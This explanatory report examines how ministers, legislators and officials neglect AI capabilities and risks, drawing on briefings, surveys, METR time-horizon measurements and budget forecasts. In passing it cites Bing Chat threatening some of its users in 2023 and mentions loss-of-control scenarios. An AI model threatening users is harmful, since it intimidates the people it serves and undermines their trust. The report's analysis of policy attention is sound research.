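# Institutional neglect of AI capabilities and risks by policy elites

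## What counts as institutional neglect of AI

Institutional neglect of AI means that a body responsible for a public matter, such as a finance ministry or a parliament, gives AI less attention, analysis or preparation than the evidence available to it warrants. Some critics say that officials have little idea what current AI systems can do, or that governments still plan budgets and schools as though AI were a side issue. Others say that institutions neglect warnings, now made by the heads of AI companies as well as academics, that advanced AI could end human civilisation. Their opponents say that politicians already make too much of AI.

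AI can be the subject of summits and news coverage and still be neglected by the offices that have to deal with it, so identifying neglect requires a careful definition. Governments held AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025, and India hosted another in 2026. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly warned of human extinction. Within days, according to The Irish Times' *‘A lot of ’em can’t even spell AI’* (2026), debate over AI was "everywhere" in the United States.

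### Whose neglect, and of what

Policy elites are people whose positions let them set the public agenda or decide policy: ministers, legislators, senior officials, central bankers, heads of policy institutes and leading editors. Writers on AI often use "elites" more loosely. *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions that Luke Muehlhauser assembled with two interns from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not define the term. One optimist in it refers to "the people with the most power", and a commenter found it easier to replace "elites" with "government". The narrower definition used here excludes AI executives and billionaires because, despite their influence, they have no official responsibility for the labour market or national security.

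*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific assessment that governments initiated at Bletchley Park, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, in specific conditions. The conditions matter because performance is uneven. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad while still struggling to count the objects in a picture. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most or all intellectual work, though definitions vary, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people at essentially all of it.

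Existential risk means the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. Bengio and colleagues' glossary has no entry for superintelligence or existential risk. Its nearest entry is "loss of control scenario", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

In this report, "ordinary effects" are all effects of AI short of catastrophe, however large. The American senator Bernie Sanders listed many of them at a conference in September 2026, according to The Irish Times: lost jobs, young people relying on chatbots for emotional support, declining literacy in schools, surveillance, and threats to elections.

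### The three conditions

In this report, an institution neglects AI when it is responsible for the matter in question, could have obtained the relevant evidence, and gives the matter less attention or preparation than that evidence warrants.

It is usually easy to tell which institution is responsible for an AI issue. A labour ministry needs a view on AI and jobs whatever it thinks about extinction risk, while a fisheries agency doesn't need a view on extinction risk at all. Responsibility is harder to assign when an issue falls outside every department's remit, as is often the case with existential risk. It then lies with whoever sets the remits, which in most countries is the head of government or the legislature. Editors and heads of policy institutes have a weaker duty, since no statute obliges a newspaper to cover anything, and a charge of neglect against them should be milder.

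Evidence counts if an institution could have obtained it, even if it never did. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to the panel that advised on the report by Bengio and colleagues. Ministers from Britain and India signed forewords to it, and staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, served in its secretariat. Those governments can hardly claim that they were not informed. The evidence must also have existed when the institution acted, so evidence from 2026 cannot show that a ministry was neglectful in a plan it wrote in 2022. Some evidence is held by companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes the case of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft patched the faults but never published a report on what had gone wrong. When a company holds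 the facts, an institution can fairly be blamed only if it had the power to ask for them and did not.

People disagree mainly about the third condition, partly because the evidence is inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues find that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly plateau, slow down, continue at its present pace or accelerate dramatically. That range makes it hard to say how much preparation is warranted. Officials who act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

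People also disagree about how much evidence policymakers need before acting, so two officials could accept all the same published findings and still disagree about whether their ministry is neglecting AI. Casper and colleagues argue that a very high standard of evidence itself produces neglect, because it excludes anything that is hard to measure or has never happened before. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped engineers discount safety warnings before the tenth. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom they quote, disagree. They say that estimates of the probability of AGI risk are not meaningful without past data to calibrate against, and that policymakers should not act on them.

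Some of this dispute is about whether to regulate AI, not whether to study it. Banning or licensing a technology on weak evidence risks serious harm, but finding out more takes little effort, and Casper and colleagues mainly argue that uncertainty is a reason to do so. The Princeton pair's objection to speculative probabilities doesn't count against this. People on both sides could therefore accept a modest version of the third condition: the institution has made someone responsible for following AI, that person has read the main assessments, and somebody has worked out how two or three plausible futures would affect the institution's own work. A finance ministry that has a forecast for 2030 but has never asked how it would change if AI did not plateau falls short by nearly anyone's standard. A ministry that asked and then decided to do little has not neglected the matter, though it may have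 decided badly.

On this reading, an institution can neglect AI even if the warnings turn out to be false, just as a fire inspector who never visits a building neglects it even if it never catches fire.

### Four forms of neglect

The sociologist Stanley Cohen grew up in apartheid South Africa and later documented torture in Israel. His book *States of Denial* (2001) covers how people and governments respond to knowledge of atrocities, and classifies denials by what the speaker denies.

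Literal denial is the claim that something did not happen or is not true. On 14 September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI had called for slower development, President Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). Cohen's scheme fits this case imperfectly, because he had in mind massacres, which either took place or did not, whereas a risk is a probability that nobody can yet check. But calling the warnings a hoax is a checkable claim that they are fabricated. Whatever the true odds, a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and a chapter on loss of control is not a fabrication. Trump's posts also credited the administration with having stopped AI companies from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which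 would make little sense if there were nothing to stop.

In interpretive denial, the speaker accepts a fact but gives it a more comfortable meaning. Cohen's examples include officials who call dead civilians "collateral damage". For AI, Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes a speech in which the novelist and technology writer Cory Doctorow calls AI "just a word guessing program". Doctorow does not dispute that the program produces the text, and the phrase is a fair, if rough, description of how a language model generates its output. It leads to denial when a reader infers from the mechanism that the output cannot amount to much. Doctorow holds no public office, but Transformer finds the same line in several left-wing magazines, whose editors help set an agenda.

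In what Cohen calls implicatory denial, people accept the facts and their meaning but not what these imply for their own conduct. David Sacks, who had served as Trump's adviser on AI, told the companies that if their unreleased models were scary enough to justify slowing down, he supported their "decision to be responsible". The Los Angeles Times included the remark among Republican rejections of regulation. It is an imperfect example because Sacks granted the danger only for the sake of argument, but he left the duty to act entirely to the companies rather than the government. An official who affirmed the danger in her own voice and then changed nothing would be a clearer case. Cohen also cautions that sometimes a person really can do nothing. A small country with no AI industry has a decent excuse for not restraining frontier models, but a much weaker one for ignoring the effects of chatbots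 in its own schools.

Unawareness is a fourth form, separate from denial, because people cannot deny something they have never heard of. Cohen classed genuine ignorance as literal denial, but he also described what he called the denial paradox: calling someone's "I didn't know" a denial assumes that she did know.

Nate Silver's *It's time to come to grips with AI*, from early 2025, described "political types" as "often largely clueless about AI beyond vague mood affiliation". This is one writer's impression, though he had talked to dozens of people for a book that covers AI, and he was equally critical of AI experts' political skills. *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, by the historian Rutger Bregman, describes sceptics who tried ChatGPT in 2023, saw it fail at a limerick and never went back. It also reports that the Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude,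 a rule that would keep people unaware whatever its purpose. Unawareness normally excuses a private citizen, but it is the simplest kind of neglect in an institution that has the responsibility and can readily get the evidence. Staying uninformed because knowing would harm one's interests is usually called strategic ignorance, and it is considerably more culpable.

### A grid of objects and forms

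The grid below pairs each form of neglect with each thing that can be neglected, because the two vary independently. Entries with names are real cases, and the rest are hypothetical.

| | Unaware | Literal denial | Interpretive denial | Implicatory denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | An official last tried a chatbot in 2023 | "AI cannot do that task", when it can | Doctorow: AI is just a word guessing program | "AI can do half our casework", and the staffing plan stays the same |
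| **Ordinary effects** | Forecasters have never come across the research on AI and jobs | Helberg: AI discrimination is a problem that does not exist | "That is the business cycle, not AI" | "AI fraud is rising", and nobody gets the job of fighting it |
| **Existential risk** | A legislator has never heard the argument | Trump: AI takeover is a hoax | "The companies say this to sell their products" | Sacks: the companies may slow down if their models scare them |

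The Helberg entry is the weakest of the four. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford University centre, called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem that really doesn't exist", a remark quoted by Casper and colleagues. They cite several studies in which language models kept making biased associations about groups of people even after developers had trained them not to voice open prejudice. Helberg could reply that a biased association inside a model is not the same as an employer turning down an applicant. If he had said only that the evidence of harm was thin, his remark would count as disagreement rather than neglect, but he said that the problem doesn't exist.

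The cells are worth keeping apart partly because they call for different remedies. A good briefing corrects unawareness but may do nothing for implicatory denial. Cohen saw this first-hand when a report on torture that he helped write in Israel got enormous press coverage, including drawings of the methods, and the silence soon returned. He later mocked the campaigner's "touching faith" in the phrase "if only they knew".

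### Hard cases

If a minister reads the evidence on extinction, hears both sides and concludes that the risk is too remote to plan for, she is disagreeing, and the definition should not count that as neglect. Real cases are harder to classify. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California bill aimed at future risks from advanced models, arguing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked for an approach rooted in "science and fact". Casper and colleagues put a passage from the Lofgren letter, with the subject blanked out, beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and ask readers to guess which is which.

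The quiz doesn't prove much, because honest and dishonest requests for evidence use the same words. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against judging people by quotations out of context. A person's later actions are more revealing. Someone who wants evidence will fund research, demand disclosures from companies and say what finding would change her mind. If she does none of this year after year, the request was a way of putting the matter off.

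The next case is a government that promotes AI because it thinks AI is powerful, but dismisses the dangers. The Trump administration in September 2026 comes close. Its Defense Department posted a graphic promoting "AI-First", and the president spoke of a fierce technological race with China. This government does not neglect capabilities. Any neglect is of risks, the bottom row of the grid, and even there part of its position is ordinary disagreement. A person may accept that AI is dangerous, judge a Chinese lead more dangerous still, and reasonably conclude that America should press on. That argument weighs two risks against each other, whereas calling one of them a hoax dismisses it without weighing it. Assessing a government like this therefore requires finding out whether anyone in it has compared the two risks. The posts that the Los Angeles Times quotes contain no sign of such a comparison.

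Frequent debate is poor evidence that a legislature is not neglecting AI. A legislature can debate AI every month and still employ nobody who understands it well enough to explain a test result to a committee. In *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, the former Guardian editor Alan Rusbridger argues that the technology moves too fast even for the "tech bros" to understand, let alone lawmakers. If so, lawmakers could not be accused of neglect, since nobody can neglect evidence that nobody has. Bengio and colleagues say that even developers often cannot predict what their models will be able to do, so Rusbridger is partly right. But a great deal is known, and much of it is free to read. Rusbridger's argument cannot establish how many legislatures lack this expertise, which would have to be checked in staffing records.

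### The trouble with the word "denial"

Anyone who calls someone a denier is claiming that the matter is settled and that their own view of it is correct. Cohen recognized this problem, and the first possibility he lists for any denial is that it is true and made in good faith.

In the AI debate, people on several sides accuse others of denial. Bregman takes climate denial as his model and accuses his own side, the left, of retreating from one claim to the next: AI is only a parrot, then it cannot reason, then no business uses it, then it is all a financial bubble. On 14 September 2026, the day of Trump's posts, *The Nation* published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which advises people to be afraid and regulate aggressively. Transformer quotes the same magazine, among others, for the view that AI "knows" things only as a calculator does.

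Different people held many of the positions on Bregman's list of retreats, so those positions don't show a single sceptic backing away. Anyone who did move from "it cannot do this" to "it does this at a loss" conceded a fact, as people should when the evidence supports it. Bregman acknowledges that the sceptics were right about machine-written junk, biased training data and energy use. His criticism is stronger when applied to people who still repeat a judgement they formed on the models of 2023.

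*Science and the public*, a 2016 paper on public attacks on research, distinguishes true scepticism from denial, and the distinction also applies to AI. The paper notes that people who deny scientific facts often call themselves sceptics, so a person's own label is not enough to tell which they are. A statement should be called denial only if the critic can name the particular fact at stake, show that good evidence for it was within the speaker's reach at the time, and show that she has not answered that evidence. If she has answered it, even badly, she is disagreeing. The same test applies to enthusiasts, so an official who promises that AI will rescue the tax office and ignores its failed trials is also in denial. The view that elites overrate AI deserves the same hearing as the view that they neglect it.

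A low estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction is almost never denial, because no one can point to extinction as a fact. But it can be denial to claim that no serious person worries about the risk.

### What members know and institutions do not

An institution can neglect a subject that many of its staff discuss informally. *Uncomfortable knowledge* (2012), by the anthropologist Steve Rayner, argues that an institution needs a simplified, self-consistent version of the world in order to act, and that building one means leaving out much of what people know, especially whatever contradicts the version in use. Rayner names four ways of keeping such knowledge out. In denial, officials refuse to engage with it. In dismissal, they consider it briefly and reject it as faulty or irrelevant. In diversion, they set up another activity that draws attention away from it. In displacement,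 they substitute something manageable for the real problem. A ministry engages in displacement if it measures its readiness for AI by counting how many civil servants have taken an AI course.

Breakthrough Journal's *Uncomfortable Knowledge*, an essay in Rayner's memory, opens with an example from outside AI. In early 2020 the United States announced that it would screen arrivals from China for COVID-19. No test for the virus existed yet, and many people already feared a pandemic. Officials could report that they were asking travellers whether they felt well, but they had no procedure for addressing the fear of a pandemic.

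An institution can come to neglect AI through routine decisions, without anyone lying. For example, an economist in a finance ministry might use a frontier model every day and suspect that it will change tax receipts within a few years. The ministry's forecasting model has no variable for this, and she doesn't add one because nobody could defend the number. Her superiors assemble the minister's briefing from the forecast, so the briefing leaves it out too. Cohen described a related habit, "concerted ignorance", in which the different levels of an organisation keep themselves uninformed about what the others are doing. Silence can also reinforce itself when each official wrongly assumes that her colleagues are unworried, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

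Interviews show what officials know, but establishing neglect requires evidence of what the institution has taken into account. That evidence is in its forecasts, budget lines, job descriptions, and assignments of responsibility for specific risks. A government may also have a small, well-informed and properly funded expert unit whose findings never reach the departments that write its plans.

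## Not knowing what current AI systems can do

The most detailed evidence of what legislators know about AI comes from people who have briefed them. The fullest British account is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* by Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation of the most advanced systems. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

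By her estimate, 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. They had occasionally used ChatGPT or something like it for a small job, such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, though few could follow the wider debate. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!", a view she found relatively common. Both groups welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions".

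The 80–85% estimate should be treated with some caution. ControlAI wants politicians to hear its case, so it benefits if they appear to need briefing. The estimate is one briefer's, based on her conversations. "Somewhat familiar" is a loose category, and working on AI all day may affect how she applies it. She had no control group, so her account cannot show whether parliamentarians know less than head teachers or company directors. She also met only people who agreed to a meeting, which could distort the figure in either direction. Politicians who already knew the subject had less reason to accept a 45-minute introduction, while those with no interest presumably never replied. However, she wrote the account as practical advice for other campaigners, who would have had no use for a false picture of their audience.

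An earlier account from Washington, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* by Orpheus and hath, is similar. It discusses 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held with congressional staff in May and June 2023 while working with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Staffers asked what a large language model is and how many companies build frontier AI. They typically thought AI mattered a great deal but had "100 priorities" and hadn't had time to learn about it. About 10% of offices were thinking of introducing legislation or playing a central part in someone else's.

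Orpheus had emailed staffers who handled technology policy, so this group should have known more than the average office. But most of them were junior, and ChatGPT was only about six months old, so their questions were easier to excuse than they would be now.

Neither briefer met much resistance. Most people asked for explanations, which is a sign of unawareness rather than denial. People who had already decided that AI was weak would have argued. The staffer with the recipes is a partial exception, having drawn a general conclusion from a narrow trial of the tool.

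### What the surveys measure

Polls of legislators have better samples than the briefers did, but they cover other topics. YouGov surveyed 108 MPs in May 2023 for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. The margin of error for a sample of that size is seven or eight points either way. Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports that 6% of the MPs thought existing regulators had the skills to govern AI.

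A self-rating is a poor measure of knowledge, because a confident MP may know little, and a computer scientist might well say she does not understand AI's implications for society. The poll is also out of date, since more than half of the MPs elected in July 2024 were new.

*Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by Teneo, a consultancy that helps companies win arguments, uses a more recent poll to find out which arguments about AI work. The polling firm Yonder surveyed 102 MPs in the first quarter of 2026. The MPs read lists of claims for and against AI and picked the one from each list that they thought would be most persuasive to MPs. 59% chose a safety or security argument from the claims against AI, and 64% chose faster diagnosis and new treatments in the health service from the claimed benefits to society. MPs could guess what would persuade their colleagues without knowing what any current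 model can do, so the poll doesn't show whether they know.

Nick Laitner, a Teneo director, says in Teneo's document that technical understanding of AI "continues to lag in Westminster", but this is his opinion, and he goes on to recommend that businesses educate politicians. He adds that MPs understand AI largely through products built on language models, which fits what García Martínez saw. In *'The next few months and years will be pivotal'*, Hale reports from the same research that many British technology workers doubt whether politicians understand AI. Their doubts deserve little weight, because when Teneo asked these workers to predict which arguments would persuade MPs and the public, fewer than 2% identified more than half of the strongest ones.

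American surveys also leave out how well policymakers understand AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022, in which 129 of the 7,355 contacted responded (about 2%). Of these, 96% wanted AI to be carefully managed and 65% thought it better to start regulating at once than to wait. The survey also asked how much they had heard about AI before that day, which measures exposure rather than understanding. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (February 2026) likewise reports a preference, with 57% of congressional aides favouring a mixture of federal and state rules.

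Researchers at Cornell University emailed every state legislator in the United States letters from supposed constituents, some written by people and some by a predecessor of GPT-4. The politicians could not tell which were which, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023). The experiment shows that AI could already pass as a constituent without legislators noticing. It doesn't show that legislators are unusually ignorant, because hardly anyone else could have told the letters apart either.

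A proper test would give officials a list of tasks, ask which ones a current model can complete, and compare their answers with measured results. None of these polls did that. The briefers' accounts are biased, but for now they are better evidence than the polls because the briefers heard which questions legislators needed to ask.

### Using AI without learning what it can do

Legislators use AI much more in 2026 than they did when García Martínez met them. The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* reports an analysis with Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, which found that AI had drafted one in ten words in British parliamentary debates, up from close to zero in 2024. For Canada the figure was as high as 20% in late 2025, according to CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026). Researchers at Edinburgh Napier University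 and Chalmers University of Technology got a lower figure for Britain when they looked for phrases typical of chatbots. They found AI-assisted text in 243 of 4,200 Westminster speeches, according to LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI?*.

Politicians vary widely in how much they use AI. More than half of British MPs barely use it for speeches, while the AI detector Pangram flagged three-quarters of one Conservative's contributions over the past year. In Ottawa, the Conservative MP Sandra Cobena thinks everybody is using AI, but the Liberal Greg Fergus, who describes himself as "an analog man", says he wouldn't know how.

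An MP can use AI heavily without knowing what it can do. Drafting text is one of the oldest uses of chatbots, and an MP who does it every week may never have seen a model write and test a program, or work unsupervised for hours. The Economist finds that AI-written speeches are still full of the same few formulas, so an MP who judges AI by them could reasonably think it had improved only a little since 2023.

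Knowledge of what AI can do varies across the US Congress, even within a single office. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers. One Republican aide gave Claude years of his text messages and had it build a database of every reporter he had dealt with, which updates automatically after each conversation. Representative Cleo Fields does not use AI, but his press secretary says it saves her three or four hours a week. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and roughly half are in use.

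Senate staff are not authorised to use some of the AI systems that Washington is now arguing about. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most* (2026) reports that the sergeant at arms, who is responsible for the chamber's cybersecurity, allows three chat tools but has not authorised any agents. Agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code carry out whole tasks on a computer by themselves. The security worry is real, since an agent with access to Senate files could send them elsewhere. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute accepts this but does not think it is the best reason for withholding approval, and he blames the institution's incentives. As a result, a senator's technology adviser can help write rules for agents without having used one at work. The Senate could reduce that gap by letting staff try agents on computers that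 hold no Senate data.

Knowing a system's capabilities includes knowing how reliable it is, which officials can also overestimate. In April 2026 South Africa's communications minister withdrew a draft national AI policy, already approved by cabinet, after journalists found that AI had fabricated at least six of its 67 citations. Pinto (2026), in *MPs cannot meet overseeing duty if they are unaware of AI infrastructure*, points out that nobody in the chain of review had caught the fabrications. Pinto trains South African MPs, most of whom say that they do not engage with AI, and replies that they used it before breakfast, in their spam filters and search results. That is true, but a legislator could know all about spam filters without knowing what a frontier model can do or how confidently it can invent a source.

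### Why offices fall behind

According to García Martínez, an ordinary MP has three to five staff, many of whom mainly do constituency work. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some peers have none. Hardly anyone in such an office can spend much time on AI. Most of the people she spoke to wanted to learn more but often said they lacked the time. AI may now be adding to their workload. In *The Slop Gap*, Davey (2026) describes Parliament as suffering from "agentic flooding", a surge of correspondence from people who no longer need much time or skill to write to an MP.

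Legislators are unlikely to learn elsewhere what their staff don't know. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) treats staff briefings, cues from colleagues and group deliberation as three common ways legislators learn about proposals. None of the three provides much information on a subject that few staffers and colleagues follow.

*The Politics of Attention* (2005), by the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, argues that governments usually have more information than they can use but too little attention to give it. Specialised agencies and committees can follow hundreds of issues at once, but the leaders of a government or legislature can deal with only a few at a time. Leaders therefore keep relying on a few familiar indicators and let small errors build up, then correct them all together when something forces the issue to the top of the agenda. On almost any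 subject, this produces long neglect followed by a burst of activity, which is often excessive.

Jones and Baumgartner's theory, though not about AI, explains how a legislature can receive plenty of reports on AI and still rely on an outdated understanding of it. Schiff, in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used statistical models of how issues develop over time and found that public discussion of AI tends to precede attention from federal policymakers in the United States. If so, officials will be slow to notice abilities that the public hasn't noticed, such as skill at long programming tasks.

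A busy person's evidence about AI comes mostly from her own experience of a chatbot. If she tried a free one, or a locked-down office version, she has probably underrated the best systems of the time. Slow procurement can prolong the mistake. Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that it was not uncommon for authorisation of a new tool to take more than a year. She works for POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional staff, and in every session she has led, staff have told her that they feel behind. She was asking for $1 million to set up a House office for training and support, so she had reason to stress the need, but the House could check her claim about delays.

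Direct experience can also justify a low opinion of AI. The Congressional Research Service, which writes analysis for members of Congress, tried AI on its backlog of bill summaries. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026) reports that under 3% of the results met the service's standards. An official who cites this trial has evidence from a real task. Wilson objects that the standard was close to perfection, since the acting Librarian of Congress had said that the service could not accept a single bad citation. That may be the right standard for legal summaries. The trial misleads only when someone generalises from it to everything AI can do, as the staffer did from the recipes.

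Congress once employed people to do this sort of testing and explaining. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, with a board of senators and representatives split equally between the two parties. The office's staff worked with outside specialists to explain what a technology could do and what policies Congress could choose from. After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, Congress withdrew the funding, and the office closed in 1995.

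The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment, which critics often blame for Congress's weak grasp of technology, probably did harm, because permanent staff retain knowledge that can be lost when congressional aides leave. But it cannot be the main explanation. Britain has had a Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology since 1989, and García Martínez still found most parliamentarians only somewhat familiar with AI. The American office was also slow, and its major studies commonly took more than a year. Reviving it would be contentious. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, support for increasing government capacity and expertise in AI was about 31 percentage points lower among Republican state legislators than among Democrats.

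### How quickly an impression ages

METR, an American research group that tests frontier models, measures progress by time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019.

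If horizons double every four months, an impression that was accurate 12 months ago is now too low by a factor of 8, because horizons have doubled three times since then. After 24 months they have doubled six times, and the factor is 64. The factor is 2 raised to the power of the impression's age divided by the doubling time, so it depends heavily on which doubling time is right.

| Doubling time | Impression 12 months old | Impression 24 months old |
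|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | about 4 times too low | about 13 times too low |
| 4 months (close to the AI Security Institute's estimate) | 8 times too low | 64 times too low |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | about 17 times too low | about 295 times too low |

METR's measurements provide a rough check on the four-month doubling time. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon grew by a factor of 61 in those 29 months, whereas doubling every four months would have produced a factor of about 150. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, so the true factor may be nearer 50. Doubling every four months is therefore too fast for the period as a whole, but on any of these estimates, an official still relying on her experience of GPT-4 in the summer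 of 2025 would have badly underestimated what current AI systems could do.

The calculation is less certain for 2026. METR warned in May that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it had put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Nobody can say with confidence how far horizons have risen since then, or whether they have kept doubling at the same rate. If García Martínez briefed a parliamentarian in May 2025 who has learned nothing since, that parliamentarian's information would be 17 months old by October 2026. If horizons doubled every four months, they would be about 19 times longer than the parliamentarian thought, but this estimate assumes a trend that METR can no longer measure well.

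A longer horizon doesn't mean general competence either. METR's tasks are mostly in software and related technical work, with clear instructions and results that can be scored, whereas much of a ministry's work depends on unwritten context and other people's cooperation. The model also still fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. An eightfold increase in task length does not make a model eight times as useful, and it may not improve speech-writing at all. The calculation shows how outdated an official's idea of AI's technical abilities could be, which matters a great deal for cybersecurity policy but much less for judging whether a chatbot should answer letters about bin collection.

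A briefing's explanation of how developers train language models, or of why they cannot read a model's reasons off its internal numbers, will still be broadly right in two years. Its statements about what models cannot do go out of date sooner, and a busy listener is likely to remember them because they give her a reason not to act yet.

### What makes a legislator open the email

If inattention is the main cause, it matters how legislators can be reached. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, ran a field experiment on this with a think tank that specialises in AI. In late 2021 they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six versions of the message. Each version contained a story, expert information with fact sheets, or a plain description of the think tank, and framed AI as a matter of either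 technological competition or ethics. One story concerned Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. They then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the links, or registered for or attended a webinar in December.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the plain description, and stories raised it by 34%. The difference between the two was negligible, and Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories work as well as expertise even on a technical subject. Offices responded equally to the competitive and ethical framings.

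These are relative increases. If one office in twenty had responded to the plain email, a 34% rise would mean that about one in fifteen responded to the story. A click also doesn't show that anyone learned anything, and it may have been an intern who clicked. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT, when an email about AI had far fewer others to compete with.

Its most useful result for explaining neglect is that legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, which supports the idea that capacity limits what offices learn. The researchers could not randomly assign staff to legislatures, so something else about those states could explain the difference. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy were also more likely to respond, so they were interested in the subject. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff,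 2024) describes a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information may need it most and are the hardest to reach.

### Whether expert knowledge reaches those who decide

Some parts of government in the UK and in US states know a great deal about what current AI systems can do. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests frontier models, some before release. US state governments have assigned committees to study AI, and *Regulating AI* (2026) analyses reports from 18 of them.

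It is unreasonable to expect every legislator to know what current AI systems can do. Parliaments divide their labour, and an MP who follows fisheries can leave AI to colleagues as long as someone warns her when it affects fisheries. In Jones and Baumgartner's account, specialists in a healthy system watch many subjects at once and pass what matters upward. Individual members' ignorance becomes institutional neglect when nobody gives that warning.

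In Britain this knowledge has reached ministers more than it has reached legislators. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Peter Kyle, the secretary of state whose department houses the institute, spoke of "the glimmers of AI agents that can act autonomously" and cited the international scientific assessment of AI. García Martínez was holding her briefings in the same months, more than a year after the government founded the institute, and found most parliamentarians only somewhat familiar with AI. The institute is not at fault for working for ministers, but this leaves legislators dependent on whoever asks for a meeting, including lobbyists.

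American legislators hear about new AI capabilities when the news is dramatic enough. In April 2026, members of a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that many of them worried openly about Anthropic's Mythos model and its apparent ability to hack banks and government agencies. But the members were reacting to what Anthropic had disclosed. A legislature that relies on company disclosures learns what a company chooses to announce, when it chooses to announce it, and needs its own experts to judge whether the claims are exaggerated.

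Informing one minister about what AI can do may not be enough in the British government. Teneo describes responsibility for AI as fragmented between the science department, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, and says prime ministers raise the subject in major speeches but struggle to stay focused on it. The science department can know exactly what a frontier model does in a test while the Treasury makes plans using outdated information.

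## Leaving AI out of economic and social planning

An institution neglects the ordinary effects of AI when it plans as though AI were not changing something it is responsible for, such as youth employment, tax receipts or fraud. This kind of neglect ought to be rare, because people can wonder what chatbots will do to call-centre jobs, and care about the answer, without believing in AGI or holding an unusual ethical theory. It is also already the job of finance ministries to plan for tax receipts and of labour ministries to plan for unemployment, whatever the cause.

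Official forecasts are one way to check whether governments account for AI in their planning. Forecasters have to make numerical predictions and publish their assumptions, and other departments then use those predictions in their own plans.

### What four official forecasters assume

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, does include AI. CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as businesses adopt generative AI more widely, though slow growth in the labour force offsets the gain. *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, a summary from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, puts the gain at only 0.1 percentage points over 2026 to 2036. If that is a yearly addition to productivity growth, the economy would be about 1% larger by 2036 than it would have been without AI.

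The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's independent fiscal forecaster, assumes twice as much. In its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published on 28 October, AI adds 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term. That is nearly a fifth of the 1.1% productivity growth the OBR expects in 2031. The OBR describes the scale and timing of AI's effect as highly uncertain.

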